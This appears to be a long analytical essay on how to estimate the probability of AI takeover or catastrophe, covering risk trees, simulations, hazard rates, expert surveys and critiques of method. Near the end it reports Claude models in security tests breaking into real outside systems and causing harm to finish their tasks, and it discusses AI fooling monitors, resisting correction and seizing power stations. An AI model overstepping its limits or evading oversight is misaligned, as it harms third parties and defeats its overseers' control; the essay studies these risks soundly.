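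Growiec and Prettner chose the inputs so that the totals would match public estimates by Yoshua Bengio (first row), Anthropic's Dario Amodei (second) and Elon Musk (third). They stress that the inputs are their own, not those people's. Because they fitted the inputs to the totals, the tree helps explain what a total might mean but is not evidence that the total is right.

A "takeover" here can result from a conflict over energy or computing power, or from companies willingly handing decisions to AI to keep up with competitors. The tree assigns zero risk if there is no takeover, so it leaves out a war that ruins both sides. It also leaves out people who misuse AI.

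### Asking experts about each step

Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for their four inputs, but researchers have asked experts about the steps of a similar tree. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed it in a report on AI systems that seek power. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes how a project called MTAIR (Modelling Transformative AI Risk) turned it into an interactive model, using Analytica, a program that displays calculations as diagrams of boxes and arrows. The usual time limit is 2070, and the steps are roughly these:

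1. People become able to build AI systems with advanced abilities that can plan and that understand their strategic situation.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems without a harmful drive for power than to build ones that have it but look useful.
4. People deploy systems of the harmful kind anyway, and these do enormous damage.
5. The human response fails, and the systems take over completely.
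6. The takeover destroys humanity's potential or severely limits it.

Carlsmith's probabilities for the six steps multiply to about 5 percent. Someone could consider every step more likely than not and get the same result, since six steps at 61 percent each also multiply to about 5 percent.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked other AI safety researchers to review the report and supply their own numbers. Their results differed greatly, with a median of 9.15 percent. A few reviewers rejected the division into steps and did not give a complete set of answers. The reviews date from August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what the same people would answer now.

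The MTAIR team used a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over probabilities, to avoid reducing this disagreement to one number. For each question, the program converts the experts' answers to log-odds, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which turns 50 percent into 0, 90 percent into 2.2 and 10 percent into −2.2. It fits a bell curve to the converted answers and converts back, which gives a logit-normal distribution whose values all lie between 0 and 100 percent. The program draws a random answer to each question from these distributions, multiplies the six answers together and repeats this many times.

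The simulated experts' answers were centred on the reviewers' median answers and varied as much as the reviewers' own answers did. About 10 percent of the simulated experts put the risk above 17 percent, and about 5 percent put it above 27 percent.

The model can also combine this result with an "outside view", an estimate that ignores the steps and is based on how often similar claims have proved right. Predictions of catastrophe and of sweeping technological change have often been wrong, partly because forecasters underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a disaster they have been warned about. An argument for a higher estimate is that a more capable species tends to displace a less capable one. The user decides how much weight to give the steps and the outside view. If the steps give 5 percent and the outside view gives 1 percent, the average is 3 percent with equal weights and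 4 percent if the steps count three times as much. Participants in a workshop on the model preferred equal weights.

The workshop also found a problem with the fourth step. An AI that people trusted with more and more responsibility could gain resources legally and take over without first doing enormous damage. The chain leaves out this kind of peaceful transfer of power stations and chip factories, which is a serious gap in an estimate about contested resources.

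### Why more doubt can seem to mean less risk

The MTAIR team started from Carlsmith's 5 percent risk estimate and added increasing uncertainty to each answer behind it, and the median risk fell to about 0.75 percent. The drop probably doesn't mean the danger is smaller, because it came from assuming we know less about it.

If a scenario has two steps and each has a 50 percent chance, the risk is 25 percent. If the analyst instead thinks each step's chance is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent, the four equally likely products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent. Their median is 9 percent, but their mean is still 25 percent.

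The mean is the right figure for a decision, so an analyst who cannot tell which of the four cases is true should act as if the risk were 25 percent. In the MTAIR model, the mean hardly changed as the uncertainty grew.

Some researchers think that several things must all go right for humanity to survive. Framing the question this way reverses the illusion, so that more doubt seems to make the world more dangerous. If survival needs two successes, each with a chance of either 10 or 90 percent, the median chance of survival is 9 percent and the median risk is 91 percent, while the mean risk is 75 percent.

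The mean stays put only if the answers are independent. For two uncertain chances *x* and *y*, the rule is

E[*xy*] = E[*x*]E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*),

where E stands for the mean and the covariance, cov, is positive if *x* and *y* tend to be high together. The MTAIR model assumes that the covariance is zero. In reality, an expert who thinks AI is hard to make safe may also doubt that people could stop it later. Suppose both steps in the example are at 90 percent or both are at 10 percent, with equal chances. The risk is then either 81 or 1 percent, and the mean is 41 percent instead of 25. With six steps the effect could be much larger, so treating the answers as independent may make the estimate a good deal too low.

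### Running a model with random inputs

A Monte Carlo simulation runs a model many times, each time drawing every uncertain input at random from a stated range, as Lo and Zhao did for 400,000 combinations. The share of runs that end in a given outcome is the estimate of that outcome's probability.

In the competition model of people and AI systems, the estimated probability that people die out depends on the range the analyst chooses for the competition coefficient α, which measures how much one AI system takes from people. If the resources could support 100 people or 300 AI systems, and the effect of people on AI systems is fixed at 0.5, people die out when α is above 1/3. When the computer draws α evenly from 0 to 1, two thirds of the range is above that threshold, so people die out in 67 percent of runs. With the same equations but α drawn evenly from 0 to 0.5, only a third of the range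 is above the threshold, so people die out in 33 percent of runs.

The result also depends on how the computer draws from the range. Suppose the analyst knows only that α is between 0.01 and 1 and thinks it is as likely to be between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1, which is a reasonable way to express ignorance about the size of a number. Under that assumption, people die out in only 24 percent of runs.

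| How the computer draws the inputs | Runs in which people die out |
|---|---|
| α evenly from 0 to 1 | 67% |
| α evenly from 0 to 0.5 | 33% |
| α from 0.01 to 1, with each factor of ten equally likely | 24% |
| α evenly from 0 to 1, AI capacity evenly from 100 to 300 | 45% |

As with games between language models, more runs do not solve this. With 100,000 runs, the first figure has a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points, but it could still be off by 40 points if the range is wrong.

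Monte Carlo simulation is useful for showing how uncertainties about several inputs combine. In the illustrative tree, suppose the chance that AI systems can contest resources is between 20 and 60 percent, and the chance that no bargain holds is between 10 and 50 percent. The average chance of war is still 12 percent, but the middle 90 percent of runs give figures from about 4 to 23 percent. Reporting that spread is more honest than reporting only the average, although the input ranges are still guesses.

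### Adding up risk over time

A tree usually gives the chance of an event by one fixed date. A hazard rate is more convenient when the danger continues for a long time and changes along the way. Growiec and Prettner write *m*(*t*) for the hazard rate at time *t* and *M*(*t*) for the chance that humanity is still alive then:

*M*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *m*(*s*) d*s*)

The integral adds up the hazard from the start until time *t*, and the exponential turns the total into a chance of survival. A total of 0.1 gives a survival chance of about 90 percent, and a total of 1 gives about 37 percent.

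With a constant hazard of 1 percent a year, the sum grows without limit, so *M*(*t*) falls toward zero and extinction is eventually certain. The average time to extinction is 100 years. If the hazard starts at 1 percent but shrinks by 5 percent a year, the sum never exceeds 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is *e*^(−0.2), or about 82 percent.

| Hazard, starting at 1% a year | Alive after 25 years | Alive after 100 years | Alive for good |
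|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 78% | 37% | 0% |
| Shrinks by 1% a year | 80% | 53% | 37% |
| Shrinks by 5% a year | 87% | 82% | 82% |

The three cases give fairly similar estimates up to 2050. Over centuries, the estimate depends almost entirely on how fast the hazard shrinks, which nobody can observe yet. Survival is possible in the long run only if the hazard shrinks fast enough. A hazard of 1/*t*, for example, gets smaller every year, but its sum grows without limit, so extinction remains certain.

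In Growiec and Prettner's paper the clock starts when AI takes over, so *M*(*t*) is not the chance of surviving from today. They describe five ways in which a takeover could end badly:

- The AI does not care about people and uses all energy and materials for something else. Survival drops to zero at once.
- The AI aims at human welfare but leaves out something vital, such as breathable air. People survive until the AI finds a way to save money by not providing it.
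- The AI's idea of welfare includes something deadly, such as a new drug that makes people blissfully happy.
- Rapid growth has side effects that build up, such as pollution or loss of purpose, and the AI does not correct its course.
- The AI stops working after people have forgotten how to live without it.

The fourth case uses the hazard rate most fully. In one version, the hazard is ε times the logarithm of consumption, where ε sets how dangerous growth is. If consumption grows at a steady rate *g* from a starting level of 1, the hazard rises linearly over time, and the average time until extinction is √(π/(2ε*g*)). With an illustrative ε of 0.001, that is about 177 years if the economy grows by 5 percent a year and about 72 years if it grows by 30 percent.

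That version makes extinction certain because it assumes that nobody ever spends anything on safety. If the people or the AI in charge noticed the danger and responded, the hazard could rise for a while and then fall.

### How much risk would be worth taking

Growiec and Prettner decline to predict the size of the risk. They ask instead how much of it a planner who wanted the best for humanity should accept in return for faster growth. In their main case, an AI takeover raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, and the planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year. They find that the planner would accept:

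- certain extinction, only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover;
- a chance of immediate extinction, only if it was below 0.28 percent;
- a chance of extinction after 50 years because the AI resists correction, only if it was below about 1.2 percent (with a 0.003 percent chance of immediate extinction as well);
- a hazard that keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, never.

These limits depend heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. In the main case, the benefit of consuming *C* times the bare minimum is 2(1 − 1/√*C*), which never exceeds 2. A hundred times the minimum is worth 1.8 and ten thousand times is worth 1.98, so the planner has little left to gain and would accept almost no risk. If the benefit is instead the logarithm of *C*, the same two levels are worth 4.6 and 9.2, and the planner would accept a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction. Growiec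 and Prettner think the main case fits studies of individual behaviour better, but they warn that people's attitudes to their own money may not apply to the survival of the species.

Even with the logarithm, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of all consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, if growth after the takeover was 30 percent.

They compare these limits with public estimates of p(doom) above 10 percent, but the 0.28 percent is the chance of disaster after a takeover, whereas a public estimate usually allows for the possibility that no takeover happens. In the tree with 50 percent at every step, the overall risk is 19 percent, but the risk after a takeover is 75 percent. Comparing only the risks after a takeover would therefore make the gap even wider.

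They go well beyond the model when they write that AI without guaranteed safety would probably reduce humanity's expected lifespan to "mere decades". For that to be true, extinction would have to be nearly certain. If humanity could otherwise expect to last 300,000 years, even a 1 percent chance of doing so would add 3,000 years to the expected lifespan.

### What the published estimates refer to

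Most published estimates come from asking people for a single number. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), and "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human power.

According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, was "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes him telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Axios gives his own p(doom) as 10 to 20 percent, while the list that Growiec and Prettner use has 50 percent. Neither p(doom) figure is tied to a specific event or date, so nobody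 can tell whether he changed his mind or answered different questions.

Some insiders give much higher figures, including Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, both cited by Klainerman (2026) in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", an outcome people could survive.

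In a survey, everyone at least answers the same question. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers collected in May and June 2026 from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. Their median estimate was 2 percent if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. In the second case, their median estimate for such a catastrophe from any cause was 15 percent.

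| Who gave the estimate | Event | Period and conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment because of AI | No date | Median 5% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | By 2100, slow or rapid progress | Median 2% or 10% |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from any cause | By 2100 | Mean 5%, about 3 points of it from AI |
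| Dario Amodei | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | No date | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Potentially within ten years | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Geoffrey Irving | Human extinction | No date | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, 2026 | Human extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Two of the entries are 10 percent, but they reflect very different views. A 10 percent chance of extinction in ten years is a risk of a little over 1 percent a year, which would add up to about 54 percent if it continued until 2100. The experts' 10 percent covers the whole period to 2100, is conditional on rapid progress, and includes catastrophes that leave more than seven billion people alive.

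To turn a conditional estimate into an overall probability, an analyst also needs the probability of the condition. If an analyst thought slow and rapid progress were equally likely and nothing in between was possible, the experts' medians would give 6 percent by 2100. To use Williams' 70 percent in a forecast, an analyst would have to estimate the chance that there will be neither regulation nor a slowdown, and the risk if either occurs. Sienicki and Sienicki point out more generally that estimates with different conditions, dates or endpoints cannot be combined directly.

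The definition of a catastrophe affects the estimates even more. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a survey by MIT FutureTech, a research group, which asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts thought 18 of these risks were each more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. But the threshold for a catastrophe was only a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. The estimates also apply only if nobody acts to reduce the risks. With practical precautions, the number of risks above 10 percent falls to five, according to the University of Queensland (2026).

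If those 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62 percent chance of an AI-driven event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, even though their forecast ran to 2050. The 18 risks surely overlap, so 85 percent is too high, but the survey results do not show by how much.

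### Whose opinions, and how good they are

An average also depends on who answers. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people answered the question about extinction or disempowerment. Their median was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent for nearly the same question, asked of an audience at Harvard University before the event began. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried about it than most, and AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

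The wording of a question also affects the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of researchers who were asked when machines would replace human work. Their median answers differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about AI that could do most jobs or about the full automation of labour.

In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, subject experts gave much higher estimates of AI risk than superforecasters did. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups on 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025. They were about equally accurate, so their track records don't yet give a reason to trust one group over the other. Accuracy over three years also may not predict accuracy about 2100. On Metaculus, forecasters face no penalty for wrongly predicting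 survival, because nobody would be left to score them if humanity died out.

AI systems are not an independent source of expertise either. In November 2026, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the same question about existential risk that researchers had answered. The models' median answer was 10 percent. The middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, while the middle 90 percent of researchers answered between 0 and 70 percent. More expensive models tended to give higher figures. But 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably repeat what people have already published. If so, adding them to the human surveys would count some of the same opinions twice.

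### From catastrophe to resource conflict

None of these surveys asked about a war between humans and AI over resources. When Kauk had the models choose the most likely cause of a catastrophe, they chose loss of control over AI in 88 percent of their answers. The other choices were malicious use, competitive pressure and failures within organisations. A fight over electricity could count as loss of control, but so could an accident or a slow transfer of power to AI.

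To use a published estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe, the analyst has to estimate what share of that risk involves a conflict over resources. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent, 60 percent of that comes from AI systems acting outside human control, and a quarter of those cases include an open fight over resources. The chance of a catastrophic resource conflict is then 1.5 percent. The 60 percent and the quarter would be the analyst's own guesses, because no survey covers them.

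That figure would still differ from the chance of war, because estimates of catastrophic risk leave out wars that humans win without a catastrophe. In the illustrative tree, wars that end in human dominance make up 3.6 of the 12 percentage points.

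## How to judge an estimate

A reader can use six checks to find most of the serious faults in a published probability without building another model, because each fault has a visible sign.

| Check | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|
| Which outcomes can the model produce? | An outcome stays at exactly 0 or 100 percent whatever the inputs |
| Where did each input come from? | A number has no source, or its source repeats someone's earlier guess |
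| Which input moves the answer most? | There is a single total and no results for other inputs |
| Do the steps depend on each other? | Two steps share a cause, but the modeller multiplied them as if they did not |
| Are any branches missing? | Everything outside the modelled path counts as safe |
| Did anyone try another kind of model? | The stated range comes only from changing the inputs |

### Outcomes and inputs

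The first check is whether the model rules out any outcome by assumption, and it can take a minute. For example, the competition equations for people and AI systems can never end in mutual destruction. That is harmless as a stated assumption, but a reader could easily mistake the zero probability for a finding.

An input may be a measurement, an expert's judgement, a number chosen to reproduce a known total, or a number invented for illustration. Measurements deserve the most trust, but they still need interpreting. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) describes two estimates of the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, a laboratory infection followed by a failure of biosecurity, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

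An estimate that calls an outcome impossible needs to give a reason that readers can examine and disagree with. When David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they tended to dispute that it could ever happen. He challenged them to name a fundamental obstacle and to think through what such a disease would be like. Afterwards only one still called it impossible, now arguing that public health services would always stop it in time.

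### Which input matters most

A sensitivity test changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed. The table applies this test to the illustrative tree with a 12 percent chance of war, using ranges that are also illustrative.

| Input | Range tried | AI dominance or loss of control | AI dominance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems can contest resources | 20–60% | 17–21% | 3–9% |
| No bargain holds, if they can | 10–50% | 16–22% | 2–10% |
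| AI side wins the war | 30–70% | 17–22% | 4–8% |
| Humans lose control without a war | 5–30% | 10–32% | 6% throughout |

The last input affects the combined risk far more than the others do, but it has no effect on AI dominance. An analyst therefore has to choose which outcome to estimate before deciding which input deserves more research.

Changing one input at a time can also miss the effect of changing several together. No single change in the table raises AI dominance above 10 percent, but setting the first three inputs to their upper limits together gives 21 percent. Sometimes one input also determines whether another helps or harms. Convergence Analysis points out that a later arrival of advanced AI might be better if making it safe is hard, but worse if making it safe is easy, because people would then wait longer for the benefits.

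An estimate's likely range will be much too wide if it is calculated by multiplying all the lowest input values together, then all the highest. If each of three independent inputs has a 5 percent chance of lying below its range, all three will do so only once in 8,000 cases.

### Steps with a common cause

Suppose two safeguards each fail to stop an AI from seizing a power station 10 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 1 percent of the time. But if both rely on the same monitoring program, and an AI can fool it 5 percent of the time, the chance that both fail rises to about 5.3 percent, even if each still fails 10 percent of the time overall.

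A fault tree is the standard diagram for such problems in safety engineering. It starts from the failure and works back through the events that could cause it, joined by "and" or "or". It represents common causes poorly. A Bayesian network can include the monitoring program as a separate item and give each safeguard one failure rate for when the program works and another for when it doesn't. But somebody has to supply all those conditional probabilities.

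A related error can arise when the median answers to separate survey questions are multiplied together. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that superintelligent AI arrives, and the chance that it causes extinction if it does. The first answers 90 and 10 percent, the second 10 and 90 percent, and the third 50 and 50 percent. The median answer to each question is 50 percent, and multiplying the two medians gives a 25 percent chance of extinction. But multiplying each expert's own answers gives 9, 9 and 25 percent, with a median of 9. Beard and colleagues warn about this gap, so a reader should check whether a survey asked about the final outcome directly.

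### Missing branches and models of another form

The easiest way to spot missing branches is to check which outcomes make up the remaining probability. In the illustrative tree, AI dominance has a 6 percent chance. The other 94 percent includes mutual destruction and loss of control, so a headline giving humanity a 94 percent chance of "staying in charge" would be wrong. Coexistence and human dominance together have only a 78.4 percent chance.

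Structural uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether the model has the right form, is harder to see. Suppose a tenth of AI accidents cause more than $10 million in damage, and an analyst wants to know what share cause more than $100 million. If accidents become ten times rarer with every tenfold rise in damage, the answer is 1 in 100. If they become ten times rarer with every additional $10 million, it is 1 in 10 billion. Both curves fit the one known fact. Researchers studying existential risks have used the first kind of curve for deaths from biological attacks and the second for deaths from influenza.

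Refining the inputs to either curve would not reveal the problem. An analyst who gave the two curves equal weight would get 0.5 percent, nearly all of it from the first. For rare disasters, the average often depends mainly on the most pessimistic model and how much weight the analyst gives it.

Convergence Analysis doubts the MTAIR version of Carlsmith's tree because it thinks a diagram of causes and effects is unlikely to capture events that are both complex and unprecedented. An analyst could at least compare such a tree with a bargaining model or a population model. If they all reveal the same weak spot, such as how quickly AI systems stop needing people, that finding is more reliable than any of their overall estimates.

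### A review of 67 estimates

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard, including asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Their original paper came out in December 2019, so it says nothing about more recent work. They sorted the claims and some untried alternatives into ten methods and rated each on four criteria:

- **Rigour:** how well it uses the limited evidence.
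- **Uncertainty:** how well it deals with doubt and bias.
- **Accessibility:** how easily a small research group can use it.
- **Utility:** how much the results help with policy and communication.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
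| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaged opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys that give some experts more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert discussion | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
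| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The best-known abstract argument is the doomsday argument. It assumes that we are randomly placed among all the people who will ever live, which makes it unlikely that we are among the very first. Different versions have produced estimates of a 20 percent chance of extinction within a century and a chance below 2.5 percent within 5,100 years. Beard and colleagues would use such arguments only for an initial estimate, which they would revise as evidence comes in.

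No method did well on everything. Large scientific models scored best where they exist, as they do for climate and influenza, but there is no comparable model of a conflict with AI. Every source on AI in the review relied at least partly on opinion. The ratings are informal judgements by three people, so small differences between rows mean little.

Beard and colleagues worried more about poor execution than about the choice of method. Researchers kept repeating weak estimates when better ones existed. Many gave no range and didn't explain their reasoning, apparently because admitting doubt makes an author look less credible. Yet a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is a good model because it reports the probability of an outcome separately from its authors' confidence in that probability. Someone making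 forecasts about AI could likewise write "10 percent, low confidence".

For AI, the review recommends more structured discussion, such as the Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. This draws on more knowledge, though some participants may change their answers just to avoid standing out.

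The 2022 tournament on existential risk had experts and superforecasters debate for months and rewarded them for persuading each other. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert ended with a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster with 1 percent. Convergence Analysis notes that the two groups did not converge on AI. Structured discussion can improve the reasons behind an estimate without producing agreement.

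In *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, Tonn and Stiefel (2013) argued that no estimate of extinction risk rested on a rigorous method. They compared seven methods and recommended combining them. In one method, an assessor gives percentages for how far each piece of evidence supports survival and how far it supports extinction, and the two need not add up to 100. Evidence that people adapt well might count 30 percent for survival and 10 percent for extinction, with 60 percent assigned to neither.

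They also wanted a panel of experts to see the results of every method before giving an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues object that this could blend quite different perspectives and introduce bias. Publishing the separate results alongside the panel's judgement would answer much of that objection, but it would not reduce the cost.

### Severity, cost and use

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) replied to the review in 2020. GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* explains his first point, that a catastrophe counts as existential only above some minimum severity, so an analyst needs both the chance of the event and the chance that it is that severe. Suppose a war between humans and AI has a 12 percent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 20 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity, an 8 percent chance of ending civilisation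 and a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The overall risk is then 2.4 percent, about 1.0 percent or 0.12 percent, depending on which of these outcomes is the threshold.

Baum also noticed from the ratings that methods with better results were harder to use. He argued that a number is worth producing only if it could affect a decision. For example, a precaution with no drawbacks is worth taking whether the risk is 1 percent or 30 percent. Decision-makers often care less about the total than about what they can learn from the analysis behind it.

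Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accept in their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, that there is a trade-off between rigour and ease of use, but they think the field could easily improve on both. They add that terms such as "existential catastrophe" can express a value judgement as well as describe an outcome. In a conflict over resources, two analysts could agree that people would survive on 2 percent of the world's electricity under AI rule and still disagree about whether to call it a catastrophe.

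Both sides are right about how much work it takes to improve an estimate, because they are discussing different kinds of improvement. Building a Bayesian network takes months, whereas adding a date, a severity threshold and a range to an existing estimate takes an afternoon.

### Whether to give a number at all

Some researchers would rather test plans than estimate probabilities. In scenario planning, an analyst describes several plausible futures and looks for a plan that works acceptably in all of them. Convergence Analysis recommends this for AI because experts disagree widely and the wording of a question can change their answers. *Democratising Risk* criticises research on existential risk for relying on simplistic models of separate threats. It also criticises the field for relying on expected values (each outcome's value multiplied by its probability) even when the probabilities are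 very uncertain.

Beard and colleagues argue that somebody has to decide which dangers get money and attention first, and that this requires quantifying them. Choosing a plan also implies assumptions about the probabilities, even if nobody writes them down.

| Plan | Value without a conflict | Value with a conflict | Best if the chance of conflict is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take no precautions | 100 | 0 | Below 8% |
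| Keep some power stations under human control | 95 | 60 | 8–71% |
| Keep AI systems out of the grid entirely | 70 | 70 | Above 71% |

A planner who looks only at the worst case would pick the third plan. But that plan has the best average outcome only if conflict is more than 71 percent likely. A planner who thought the chance was 5 percent would be accepting a much worse average outcome in exchange for safety. That may be reasonable for someone who especially dreads disaster, but they should know they are making that trade.

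The same table shows why a precise probability is often unnecessary. People who put the chance at 10 percent and at 50 percent can still choose the same plan, because they only need to know whether the chance is above or below 8 percent. Convergence Analysis acknowledges that planners will have to judge which scenarios are more likely, since a plan will probably work in some and fail in others.

It seems better to work out such thresholds before estimating probabilities, because effort then goes to disagreements that would change a decision. But the values in the table can be as doubtful as any probability, so a planner should vary them too.

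### What new evidence can change

An observation should change the input it bears on, and the rest of the estimate only through that input.

| Observation | Input it bears on |
|---|---|
| AI systems complete longer tasks without help | How soon they could contest resources |
| People keep or break promises made to AI systems | Whether a bargain holds |
| Robots become cheaper and last longer | How long AI systems need people |
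| AI systems overstep their limits during a task | Whether humans lose control without a war |
| Monitors miss more misbehaviour | Whether people can step in in time |

The first row has changed recently. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months. This is a reason to expect AI systems to be able to contest resources sooner, but it isn't evidence that they would want to.

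Under Bayes' rule, the updated odds equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that advanced AI systems will routinely ignore limits on their use of electricity. An incident that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false would raise the odds to 1 to 2, or 33 percent. Four such incidents would raise the estimate to 80 percent if they were independent, but would raise it much less if they had the same cause.

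Near misses are especially useful for estimating the probability of rare events. Beard and colleagues illustrate Gordon Woo's argument with an asteroid strike that has a 0.4 percent chance each year. A century would pass without a strike about 67 percent of the time, and an analyst who counted only strikes would then underestimate the danger. Asteroids that pass close to the Earth provide some of the missing information.

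### Intrusions by Claude models

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and were willing to cause harm to complete their task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between AI systems and no attempt to hide what had happened.

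These incidents are near misses for loss of control. They support a higher probability that AI systems will overstep their limits and that safeguards will fail at the same time. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal the potential for misbehaviour this severe, so an analyst should also give good test results a little less weight. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures and later changed its mind, which is a good reason to keep the range for this input wide.

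The four incidents cannot be turned into a rate. Anthropic searched about 481 million records, but the first stage of the search found possible signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of them. Dividing four by either number would not show how often a model with real internet access misbehaves. The incidents were also not independent, because the same outside partner built all the tests.

Later tests can narrow the input only so far. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that nobody can test a model in every situation, and that how well test results carry over to unfamiliar situations is still a central research question. In one of its studies, models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so tests can make a model look worse than it is as well as better. Models with better scores still tended to behave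 better in real use, so the tests were more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often any one would misbehave.

### Weaker monitoring

The UK AI Security Institute's findings bear on whether people would notice trouble in time. A system is monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it when it does something undesirable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) stresses that monitoring matters more while developers cannot guarantee that AI systems will behave as intended.

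This supports a higher chance of losing control. It also makes it harder to know how strong an AI side is, which could make bargaining more difficult, and makes incident counts harder to interpret. For example, if monitors catch 90 of 100 cases of misbehaviour in one year and 72 of 120 the next, recorded cases fall by a fifth even though actual cases rise by a fifth.

Neither assessment determines the probability of a conflict over resources. Such a conflict would require AI systems to pursue electricity or chips for purposes of their own, people to resist, and bargaining to fail. The Claude models were carrying out tasks people had given them, and a system that is hard to monitor may have no goals that conflict with people's. In the illustrative tree, an analyst might respond to both findings by raising the chance of losing control, if there is no war, from 15 to 20 percent. The overall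 chance of losing control without a war would then rise from 13.2 to 17.6 percent. The chance of war would stay at 12 percent until there was evidence about the inputs to that estimate.
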